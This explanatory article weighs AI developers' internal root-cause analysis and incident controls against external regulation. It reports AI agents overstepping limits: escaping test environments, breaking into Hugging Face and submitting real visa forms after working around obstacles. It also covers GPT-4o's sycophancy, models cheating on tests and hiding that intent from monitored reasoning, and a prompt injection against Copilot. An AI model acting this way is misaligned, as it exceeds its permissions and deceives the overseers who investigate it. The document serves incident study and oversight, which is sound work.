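# Internal root-cause analysis and incident controls at AI labs as an alternative to external regulation

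## What root-cause analysis is and why its use by AI developers is disputed

In a root-cause analysis, an organization systematically investigates the underlying conditions that produced a failure so that it can change them. Airlines, factories, hospitals and software companies have used the method for decades. Developers of advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now use it when one of their systems does something they did not intend. They reconstruct what the system did, look for what allowed it, fix that and watch for repeats.

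The dispute is over how much this practice can do on its own. Some executives and US officials believe developers can keep AI development safe by investigating and fixing their own failures, backed by existing law. Others point out that a company investigating itself chooses which events to examine, how thoroughly to examine them and whom to tell. They want a law or an outside body to take away some of those choices.

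### The basic terms

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit that its operator set. Such limits matter most for *agents*, AI models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers evaluate agents in a *test environment*, a closed-off computer system. An agent that gets out of its test environment has caused an incident even if it harms nobody.

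A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not. For example, engineers might discover that a test environment had an open internet connection for a month, but no agent happened to use it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the usual reason for studying near misses, which is that a collection of them can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once.

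In October 2026 the US federal standards, signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) defined an "SI control incident" in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In a *control incident*, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the rules, technical limits or safeguards that the operator uses to bound the task or keep humans in charge. The agencies count an action as instructed even if the instruction came from an attacker, so if an agent obeys commands that an outsider hid in a web page, they do not treat its action as the primary cause of a control incident.

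The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its data. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers without being directed to. But an agent that makes an unauthorized payment or writes to strangers on its own initiative has caused a control incident without any hacking.

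In one mundane case from 2026, Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this type of behavior alongside three others, including working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic rates the real-world impact as minimal. That is a developer's judgment of its own incident, and a recurring question in the dispute is who else should make such judgments.

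### From trigger to missing check

Investigators separate the *trigger*, the event that sets off a failure, from the *root causes', the conditions that let the trigger do damage. A teaching example from Google, reproduced in slides from Conf42 (2022), an engineering conference, illustrates the difference. In this invented outage, the discovery of a new sonnet sends a flood of readers to a Shakespeare search service, which goes down for 66 minutes.

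Heavy traffic triggered the outage, and an engineer who stopped there would buy more servers. The sample analysis goes on to identify a software fault that kept failed searches from releasing all the computing resources they had taken. Nobody would notice this on a quiet day, but under heavy load the losses accumulated and the failure spread through the system. A thorough investigator would then ask how the faulty code reached the live service, and a likely answer is that no test before release ran large numbers of failing searches. Root-cause analysts keep going after they have found something that explains the event because adding the missing test can prevent similar outages as well as this one.

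The change that follows is a *corrective action*. Analysts call a corrective action *strong* if it does not depend on people remembering it. For example, an automatic test that blocks the release is stronger than a handbook note asking engineers to test failed searches.

A *post-mortem* is the written account of an incident, with its timeline, causes and planned fixes. The term is used loosely, and in O'Reilly's *Postmortems*, a chapter from a manual for software engineers, "root cause analysis" and "incident review" are other names for the document. Distinguishing the inquiry from the document is useful because a company can publish a polished post-mortem after a shallow inquiry, or investigate thoroughly without publishing anything.

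Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large online services, describes how post-mortems work at a mature software company. Teams agree in advance which events require one, such as any loss of data or a monitoring failure. The team involved writes a draft, which senior engineers then review. The reviewers, all Google employees, check whether the root cause goes deep enough and whether the planned fixes have the right priority, among other things. The document then circulates inside the company and goes into an archive. The Google engineers say with confidence that the practice has reduced outages, but they give no figures.

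The handbook also insists that a post-mortem be *blameless*, meaning that it looks for faults in systems and does not punish individuals for honest errors. The reasoning is that engineers who expect punishment hide problems, which the company then cannot fix. Google gives the example of an engineer whose software release took down a critical service for four minutes despite thorough testing. The engineer reversed the change at once, received two small bonuses from peers, and in 2014 described the episode at a company-wide meeting, where thousands of colleagues applauded.

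A blameless review removes employees' fear of being punished, but it doesn't protect the company, which may still be sued over what its engineers wrote down. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that this is why companies have been so slow to share records of AI failures, since an honest, detailed account of what went wrong is what a plaintiff's lawyer hopes to find. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, and expected companies to become major contributors. Eight years later, they have not. Anyone who proposes to make companies report failures externally therefore has to address their fear of lawsuits.

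Last, *internal controls* are the rules, technical limits, monitoring and checks that a company applies to its own work. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, distinguishes preventive controls from detective controls, which aim to limit the damage once something has gone wrong. It recommends strengthening both because it assumes that incidents will happen regardless. A preventive control might restrict an agent to a short list of network addresses, and a detective control might monitor the agent for odd behavior and alert staff. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend restrictions and monitoring of this sort, along with a way to stop an agent quickly. Root-cause analysis and internal controls depend on each other, because an incident usually means that some control failed or was missing, and the analysis shows the company which.

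### Where the practices came from

The idea behind root-cause analysis came from accident investigation, especially in aviation. McGregor credits much of that industry's safety record to its habit of analyzing and archiving past accidents. Industrial quality control contributed techniques such as the "five whys," made famous by Toyota, in which an investigator keeps asking why until the answer is something the company can change. Hospitals adopted the same kind of inquiry for cases in which medical care had harmed patients, and researchers still argue about the results. Google's engineers trace blameless review to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can be fatal. Site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, then made these practices routine at software companies.

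Most AI developers are software companies and inherited that industry's routine for root-cause analysis. When a website goes down, the company that runs it investigates, and usually no outsider has any right to see the result. By contrast, a federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates airliner crashes in the United States, and the airline and the manufacturer cannot close the case themselves. Aviation's record, which people cite as proof that root-cause analysis works, therefore cannot settle whether the method works without a public investigator.

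### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Until the summer of 2026 the subject was largely hypothetical, because few people outside the companies had heard of an AI agent doing serious damage on its own. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models in a test of hacking ability had escaped their restrictions and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had gained access to outside systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it attributes all four to a misconfiguration that connected a supposedly offline test to the open internet. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,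 2026) links these disclosures to the wording of the voluntary accord on internal controls and audits that President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29. "They understand that they have to self-police," Trump told reporters that day (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). By then a British House of Commons committee had moved in the opposite direction from the accord. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) has a chapter on gaps, with headings for mandatory incident reporting and independent verification of safety claims.

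### Three questions that people run together

No one in the debate disputes that a developer should investigate its own incidents. The developer has the logs, the model and the engineers who built the test, and any outside investigator would have to start from them. Even those who want much more than internal investigation assume it is needed. GovAI, a research group, finds the present rules inadequate, and its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* treats thorough investigation as essential to understanding why AI systems misbehave.

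People disagree about whether internal investigation is enough, and much of the disagreement is about facts. The developer has to notice the incident, trace its causes far enough, make a fix that lasts and tell the other companies that run similar tests, all while competitors are releasing new models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks the incentives are already in place. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) summarizes an interview in which he called the Hugging Face break-in a matter of two engineering problems, containing agents properly and telling them which methods are off limits. Huang added that a company that ships an unsafe product faces civil and perhaps criminal liability, and that nobody is forcing any lab to ship an untested one. More than 1,300 employees of AI labs, however, had signed a letter saying that each company is under intense competitive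 pressure not to slow down alone.

Another objection to regulation is that it could discourage openness. Timothy Laseter, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, fears that companies will hide their failures if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. A colleague, Chris Parker, draws a more mixed lesson from product recalls. Companies often know of defects that customers and regulators cannot see, so a workable system has to encourage disclosure and penalize silence. Neither argument shows that internal investigation is enough. Laseter's concerns how a reporting rule should treat companies that comply, and Parker's leaves room for a regulator.

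Checking the results is a separate matter, because someone can trust developers to investigate and still want an outsider to review the work. Huang, for example, backed third-party safety auditors in the same interview. Reviewers range from company colleagues to public inspectors, and they differ in what they can do when the company objects. An auditor hired by the company sees only what the contract allows and may be lenient to get the contract renewed. An inspector with legal powers can demand documents but may lack the expertise to understand them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, tries to combine the strengths of companies and government. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the arrangement as a division of labor in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

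When people treat the three questions as one, they start to mistake a careful post-mortem for proof that outside review is unnecessary, and they hear a call for inspectors as a complaint about the engineers.

People take three positions on the second and third questions. Some argue that developers' own controls and investigations, backed by existing law such as product liability, are enough, and that new legal duties would do more harm than good. Others want *external regulation*, meaning legal duties, enforced by a public authority, to report serious incidents and accept outside investigation. A third group proposes *supervised self-regulation*, in which an industry body writes and enforces the rules while a government agency oversees that body and can overrule it.

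## How an AI developer investigates an incident and corrects its cause

An investigation starts when someone notices that an AI system did something wrong, and it ends when the developer decides whether to let the system run again. In between, staff stop the activity, save the records, reconstruct the order of events, look for causes, change something and test the change. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA adapted the software industry's routine for handling incidents mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The guidance lists ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

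Preparation comes first because a developer needs to have logs and a shutdown switch in place before an incident occurs. The agencies ask developers to decide in advance what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, to rehearse their response, and to give outsiders a way to report problems. They also want developers to limit each agent's access to what its task needs, and to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

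### Deciding whether an event counts

An Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications on a live State Department site after its practice form failed to load. The case is a useful test of the agencies' definition of a control incident. A department official said that one application arrived in May and 19 in August, and that the episode compromised none of the department's systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

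The model's action was uninstructed, because nobody had told it to use the live site and no attacker had planted an instruction. The task covered only a practice copy, and the agencies count an operator's implicit limits as well as its explicit ones. They also count events that affect nobody outside the company. Their definition also requires the action to be "significant" but doesn't specify what that means. Twenty forms that nobody processed might look trivial, or they might look serious because the model did the same thing in May and again in August before Anthropic reported it. Hoefer thinks the episode closely resembles a control incident. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so for now each developer decides whether its own systems' actions are significant.

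If the model had opened the live form and then stopped, Anthropic could have studied the event as a near miss. The agencies use that term only for events that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident.

### Detecting the event

A developer can learn of an incident from live monitoring, a complaint, or a search through old records. Anthropic found its first hacking incidents through a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic used an AI agent to scan about 141,000 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what a model read and did, and identified three incidents.

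The scan had missed some transcripts. Anthropic said in September that staff noticed the gap in August while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

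Checking that a detector finds known incidents again is a sensible test, and the agencies also ask developers to validate their monitors. The test is limited, though, because the first pass looked only for signs of internet access and could have missed an agent that broke a rule inside Anthropic's own systems.

### Stopping the activity and keeping the evidence

Staff might contain an agent by cutting its network connection, canceling its passwords or shutting it down, and might contain a faulty chatbot by restoring the previous version. The agencies recommend building these mechanisms in advance and writing a response policy that software can enforce automatically, which makes sense because an agent can take many actions while a person reads an alert. They also advise developers to route any network access through a monitored gateway, so that staff have one place to cut the connection and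 one record of the traffic.

Staff have to save the evidence at the same time, because shutting down a temporary computer can erase its files. This is more urgent when developers follow the agencies' advice to run agents on single-use machines. According to Hoefer, the agencies also ask for tamper-resistant logs, which nobody can alter or delete without leaving a trace. A developer might copy each entry immediately to a separate system that the agent cannot reach. An agent with a command line might interfere with the records of its own failures, either on purpose or while cleaning up files, which ordinary programs rarely do. Such logs also protect against employees who might want to change the record.

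An investigator needs more than the model's output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep complete, time-stamped inputs and outputs for every component of an agent. One such component is the *scaffolding*, the conventional software that assembles the model's instructions and passes its commands to tools. A bug in the scaffolding can look like a mistake by the model. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix an error because the scaffolding passed the model only part of the error message.

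Privacy and storage costs limit how long companies keep such logs. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt for no storage. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that developers can extend when an investigation needs it, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. Deleting logs too early can make an investigation impossible. Anthropic found a January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts from that evaluation.

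### Rebuilding the timeline

Investigators next put the records in order to see what the agent read, what it wrote in its reasoning, which command it sent and what came back. If several agents worked on the task, investigators have to match up the agents' logs.

For the visa forms, the timeline would start with the task, then show the failed page, the model's discovery of the live form and the submission. A thorough investigator would also record when Anthropic noticed the applications and when it told the State Department (October 8, according to Aydogan), because the developer can fix the causes of a slow response too.

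For each step in the timeline, investigators ask whether the incident would have happened without it, because the timeline alone does not show which steps mattered.

### Sorting the causes

Aviation investigators use a standard checklist at this stage to trace a pilot's error back through cockpit conditions and the quality of supervision to the airline's own practices. Ezell and colleagues adapt the idea to AI agents. They sort causes into three classes and match each class to the records an investigator would need to test it.

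| Class of cause | What it covers | Main records needed |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions to the model (the *system prompt*), scaffolding | System documentation, logs of changes between versions, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual factors | How the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, what information it encountered | User prompts, web pages and other outside material, each tool's version, permissions, state and errors |
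| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action | The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, timestamps |

System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so a single one can cause many similar incidents. In May 2025, for example, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, and it began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Contextual factors vary with the situation. A shopping assistant might give good advice except when a busy database fails to return the customer's past orders.

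Cognitive errors are the last step in the chain leading to harm. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent adding payments to a website. It might overlook an existing page and build a duplicate, which is an error of observation. It might also write its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one is available, which is an error of decision. The researchers use "cognitive" for visible flaws in behavior and do not assume that a model thinks like a person.

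An incident usually has more than one kind of cause, and different people can fix them. Suppose an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer could improve how it filters what the agent reads, and the company that uses the agent could block websites known to carry such instructions.

In 2025 security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues analyzed the case using public information. They could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the malicious text, but not whether the model had mistaken the attacker's commands for the user's or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These explanations call for different fixes, and an investigator would need the model's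 reasoning and activity logs to determine which is correct.

In the visa case, the missing practice form and the live internet connection are contextual factors. The choice to submit the real form is a decision error. A system factor may have contributed to that error if training rewarded the model more for finishing tasks than for stopping when something was wrong. Only Anthropic can investigate this possibility, because outsiders don't have the training records.

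### Why a model is harder to investigate than ordinary software

When a conventional program fails, an engineer can often reproduce the failure with the same input and find the faulty line. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce harmless behavior on one run and harmful behavior on the next. NIST, NSA and CISA cite this variability as one reason standard cybersecurity practice is not enough for agents.

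Rare behavior is especially hard to reproduce. Suppose an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 runs. An engineer who repeats the task 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. The runs also have to match the original conditions, including the model version, settings, scaffolding and the state of every tool. If the agent used a live website, that site may have changed.

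The model's written reasoning can help investigators find the cause. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a coding test before they did it. But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

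When OpenAI researchers penalized a model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing its intentions in its reasoning. So a developer that responds to an incident by training away the incriminating text may remove the evidence without stopping the behavior.

A careful investigator treats the model's written reasoning as a hypothesis and tests it. If the model wrote that it used the live visa form because the practice copy was missing, the investigator can restore the copy, run the task many times and see whether the model still uses the live form.

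Interpretability tools provide another kind of evidence by letting researchers examine a model's internal computations directly. They can show that a certain concept was active when the model acted, but this falls far short of fully explaining the action. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers who traced such computations in one of the company's models said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were short, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps. Researchers have continued to improve these tools, but investigators cannot yet rely on them to explain an incident.

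Causes that lie in training are also more expensive to test, because the developer may have to train another version of the model without the suspect change. By contrast, an engineer can delete a suspect line of code and run the program again within minutes.

Standards for this work are still at an early stage. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the European Union's draft code of practice required a root-cause analysis after serious incidents, but that the EU had not described how to conduct one. The future work listed in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) includes monitoring, evidence collection and an update to the agency's general incident response guidelines.

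### Fixing the cause and deciding to resume

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the visa forms and similar cases. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's findings, says access stays off until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that a model that cannot finish a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company thinks clearer instructions about the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary might have prevented some of the failures. Because users give agents vague tasks every day, it also relies on training and classifiers (automatic filters).

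These fixes differ in strength. Turning off the internet connection prevents a model under evaluation from submitting a live form, and nobody has to remember anything. But the measure is temporary, and it doesn't help customers whose agents need the web. Clearer instructions are a weak fix because every test author must remember to write them, and hospitals have often been disappointed by fixes that rely on memory. Training could be the strongest fix because it would change the model's underlying tendency wherever customers use it, but its effect is also the hardest to verify.

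An engineer can check that the test environment is cut off from the internet by trying to connect from inside it. To check whether training has reduced persistence, the developer needs many runs on tasks with broken forms and missing files, including tasks unlike those it used in training. The agencies recommend that people and AI systems try to defeat a control before the developer relies on it, but they would allow AI systems to do this only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

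The agencies then ask the developer to verify and strengthen containment before it lets agents resume. Hoefer adds that the agencies call for an after-action report, which software engineers call a post-mortem. Their last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Anthropic briefed the White House on its October cases and notified each government agency involved. It did not publicly name the affected organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

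The practices are voluntary, so the developer decides when the evidence is good enough to resume. A White House task force told companies in October that they must disclose and remedy incidents, but according to Aydogan, its statement specified no penalties.

### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update in 2025 describes the whole process for an incident that didn't involve a break-in. On April 24 and 25, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon posted examples of it praising foolish business ideas and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. OpenAI's written principles for its models already required them to avoid it, so the update broke the company's own rule.

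OpenAI watched the reactions over the weekend. Late on Sunday, April 27, staff changed the system prompt to curb the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The company published a short explanation on April 29 and a fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

The release triggered the incident. To explain the underlying cause, the post-mortem describes how OpenAI updates a model. Several scoring systems, called reward signals, rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a correct one. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting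 sycophancy.

OpenAI was tentative about the cause, writing that changes "which had looked beneficial individually, may have played a part in tipping the scales". It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Ezell and colleagues use the episode to show that the cause of a system failure may not be obvious even to the developer.

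OpenAI's tests gave it little reason to stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. The company had also given the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of everyone else. This comparison was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied on what users enjoy in the moment, which had probably misled the training too.

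OpenAI also had experienced staff talk with each new model before release. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, but some said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. Managers released the update anyway because its test results were good, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

The restored version ended the incident but did nothing to prevent another, so OpenAI also promised a set of changes. The changes below are sorted by how much each depends on people remembering to act and using good judgment.

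| Promised change | What it depends on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust training to steer models away from sycophancy | Whether the new training works in situations that OpenAI did not test | Strong if it works |
| Measure sycophancy before each release | Whether the test catches new forms of it, and whether a bad score stops the release | Strong if the block is automatic, otherwise moderate |
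| Treat behavior problems as grounds to block a launch, even when the numbers look good | Managers who will delay a popular product | Moderate |
| Let volunteers try some versions early | Volunteers who notice problems and staff who act on what they hear | Moderate |
| Give more weight to hands-on testers | Managers who remember this under pressure | Weak |
| Announce even small updates, with their known limitations | Users who read the announcements | Weak as prevention, though it may speed up detection |

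The promise to block launches over a model's behavior addresses the April mistake most directly, but company managers would still make the decision, and they would again have to weigh an expert's unease against encouraging data. A sycophancy test makes that choice easier because it gives them a numerical measure of what worries the expert.

OpenAI has since acted on the first two promises. Its safety report on GPT-5, released in August 2025, describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. In early measurements in ChatGPT, sycophancy in responses to free users was about 70 percent lower than with GPT-4o. OpenAI took these measurements itself, but they are better evidence than a statement that it has revised its procedures, because they measure the model's behavior.

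When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The company then made GPT-5 friendlier, and this time it reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In October 2025 it said it would add tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety checks for new models. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

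## The case for relying on developers' own controls

OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within five days of releasing it, without a regulator's order. Supporters of relying on developers' own controls think developers can fix most AI failures this way. They argue that the company that made the mistake sees the evidence first, can change the product quickly, and risks lawsuits and lost customers if it does nothing. In their view, new legal duties would slow this work and add little to it.

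### Huang's engineering argument

Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave the fullest version of the argument in two interviews in September 2026. On September 14 he spoke at the All-In Summit, an event run by a technology podcast whose hosts include David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump. According to the Chinese news report *黄仁勋再谈AI危险论* (杨, 2026), Huang said companies should analyze the root causes of safety incidents as engineering problems and control them through technology, procedures and testing. A longer Chinese record of the talk, *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (虎嗅网, 2026), includes the next step, making the fix a permanent part of how the company works so that the failure doesn't recur.

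Huang also suggested that such routines might be weak at the leading AI developers because they are turning from research laboratories into engineering companies and may have handled the change clumsily. An engineer has to treat a surprising result as a possible defect, even if a researcher could welcome it as a discovery. Huang praised the courage of a former Anthropic researcher who had spoken out about the company, and said that everyone must take whistleblowers seriously, but he called the researcher's forecasts about AI unscientific. He complained that people pushing for regulation lump together separate matters, such as weak internal controls, voluntary pauses and predictions of catastrophe.

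In an interview with Ezra Klein that The New York Times published nine days later, Huang blamed the Hugging Face break-in on poor containment and poor alignment. Engineers have long experience of containing software but know much less about alignment, and Huang would keep a product off the market if its alignment problem were unsolved. Dellinger (2026), in *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models*, quotes him comparing such a product to a robotaxi that cannot handle some difficult road condition. Huang said "Don't ship it" if the engineers have no idea how to train the car to the expected safety standard.

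Huang also wants developers to put most of their effort into checking their work. He told Klein that Nvidia spends about 80 percent of its effort on verification and 20 percent on design, while most AI labs put 80 percent into making models more capable. Dina reports that Huang expects the labs to reverse that split and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

The history of chipmaking gives this some support. Chip designers adopted heavy verification without a regulator telling them to, because a flaw etched into silicon is very expensive to correct. In 1994 a division error in Intel's Pentium processor cost the company $475 million. An AI developer can usually change a model after release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so it risks less by checking less beforehand.

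A rule against shipping unsafe products would also have missed the incidents that started the debate, because they happened during testing. Huang told Klein that if labs say they cannot contain their experiments at all, "we have to shut the labs down." A lab that could contain its agents but fails to is a harder case, and Huang is relying on that lab to investigate itself properly and to fear liability.

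The robotaxis in his comparison are subject to more law than he proposes for AI. In California a company needs a state permit to run driverless cars, and a federal order requires operators to report crashes. In October 2023 the state suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise's managers could always have kept an unsafe car off the road, but because the company needed a permit, the state could do so too.

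*Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) reports that Huang is not opposed to regulation but considers the current debate a "distraction". At the All-In Summit, he proposed independent evaluators modeled on financial auditors. This comparison also involves a good deal of law, since US law requires listed companies to hire auditors, and Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect those auditors after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

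Nvidia has money at stake on both sides of the question. It sells the chips that train and run the largest models, so it profits when developers move fast. It also now owns Hugging Face, as TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) points out, so it has a direct interest in other companies' agents staying inside the systems they are meant to run in.

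### Knowledge, speed and candor

One argument that does not depend on Huang is that developers know things about their systems that a regulator would take months to learn. A rule on test environments written in 2025 would probably have covered network isolation, but not an agent that swaps a practice visa form for the real one. Engineers who see this happen can add the case to their next round of tests within days. This only works if they see it, though, and Anthropic's model filed more visa forms three months after the first.

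Developers can also act within hours. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday. A US agency that wants to change a rule usually has to publish a draft, collect comments, answer them and then defend the result in court, which can take years. The comparison is a little unfair, because fixing one product is a narrower task than writing a general rule. An agency that already has the power to halt the use of a product can also act quickly. In January 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 airliners the day after a panel blew out of one in flight.

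A related worry is that lawmakers will write rules that fit only today's technology. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. About six weeks after the law came into force in August 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers by computing for longer after each question. The threshold doesn't count that extra computation. The European Commission can revise the threshold, and lawmakers can avoid some of the difficulty by setting a duty and letting companies choose how to meet it, as California has done. Still, o1 illustrates the risk of writing detailed technical rules.

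The argument that is hardest to answer is that external regulation would make post-mortems less candid. If a regulator is going to read a post-mortem, the company's lawyers will want to edit it first, and managers may prefer an inquiry that stops early. The regulator would then receive more documents, but engineers would learn less from them. How much candor is lost depends on what the regulator does with an honest report. Aviation authorities promise leniency to pilots who report certain kinds of their own errors, and pilots do report them.

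Huang also makes an argument about smaller companies. He told the All-In audience that investors had put $400 billion into AI startups in six months and that 80 percent of those startups used open models, which anyone can download and modify. Rules designed with OpenAI in mind could heavily burden a company with ten employees. That is a good reason to exempt small companies, but it does not support exempting OpenAI.

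### The White House accord

The Trump administration adopted this approach on September 29, 2026, when Trump and six executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The document is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Huang signed for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord's starting premise that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company that trains or deploys the most advanced models commits to four layers of controls and audits.

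The table sets out the four layers. Its last column illustrates how each layer might catch the fault behind Anthropic's four hacking incidents, a live internet connection in a supposedly offline test. That column is not part of the accord.

| Layer | What the company commits to | How it might catch an open connection |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Software blocks the connection and alerts staff |
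| Internal checking team | Ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that problems get fixed | Staff try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before a run |
| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | The auditor repeats the attempt on a sample of tests |
| Independent committee of the board of directors | Oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | Directors see that the fault keeps recurring and press managers to explain why |

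If a company carries out these commitments, people who did not build a test will check it, and people who do not report to the chief executive will hear the result. Directors also have legal reasons to pay attention. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore clear warnings of a serious safety problem. Boeing's directors settled such a suit over the 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million in 2021. A committee that receives regular audit reports will find it hard to claim it did not know about a problem.

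The wording of the auditor's task leaves a large gap, however, because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer allows its agents to use the live web during evaluations and monitors them only for hacking. Its monitoring could work as designed, and pass the audit, while an agent files visa applications on a government website. To find this weakness, an auditor would have to assess whether the controls are adequate, which the accord doesn't clearly call for.

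The reported terms set no penalty for noncompliance and no deadline for starting. They also do not require companies to publish their audits or disclose incidents to outsiders. The accord states the hope that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but those groups may never see a report. Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding".

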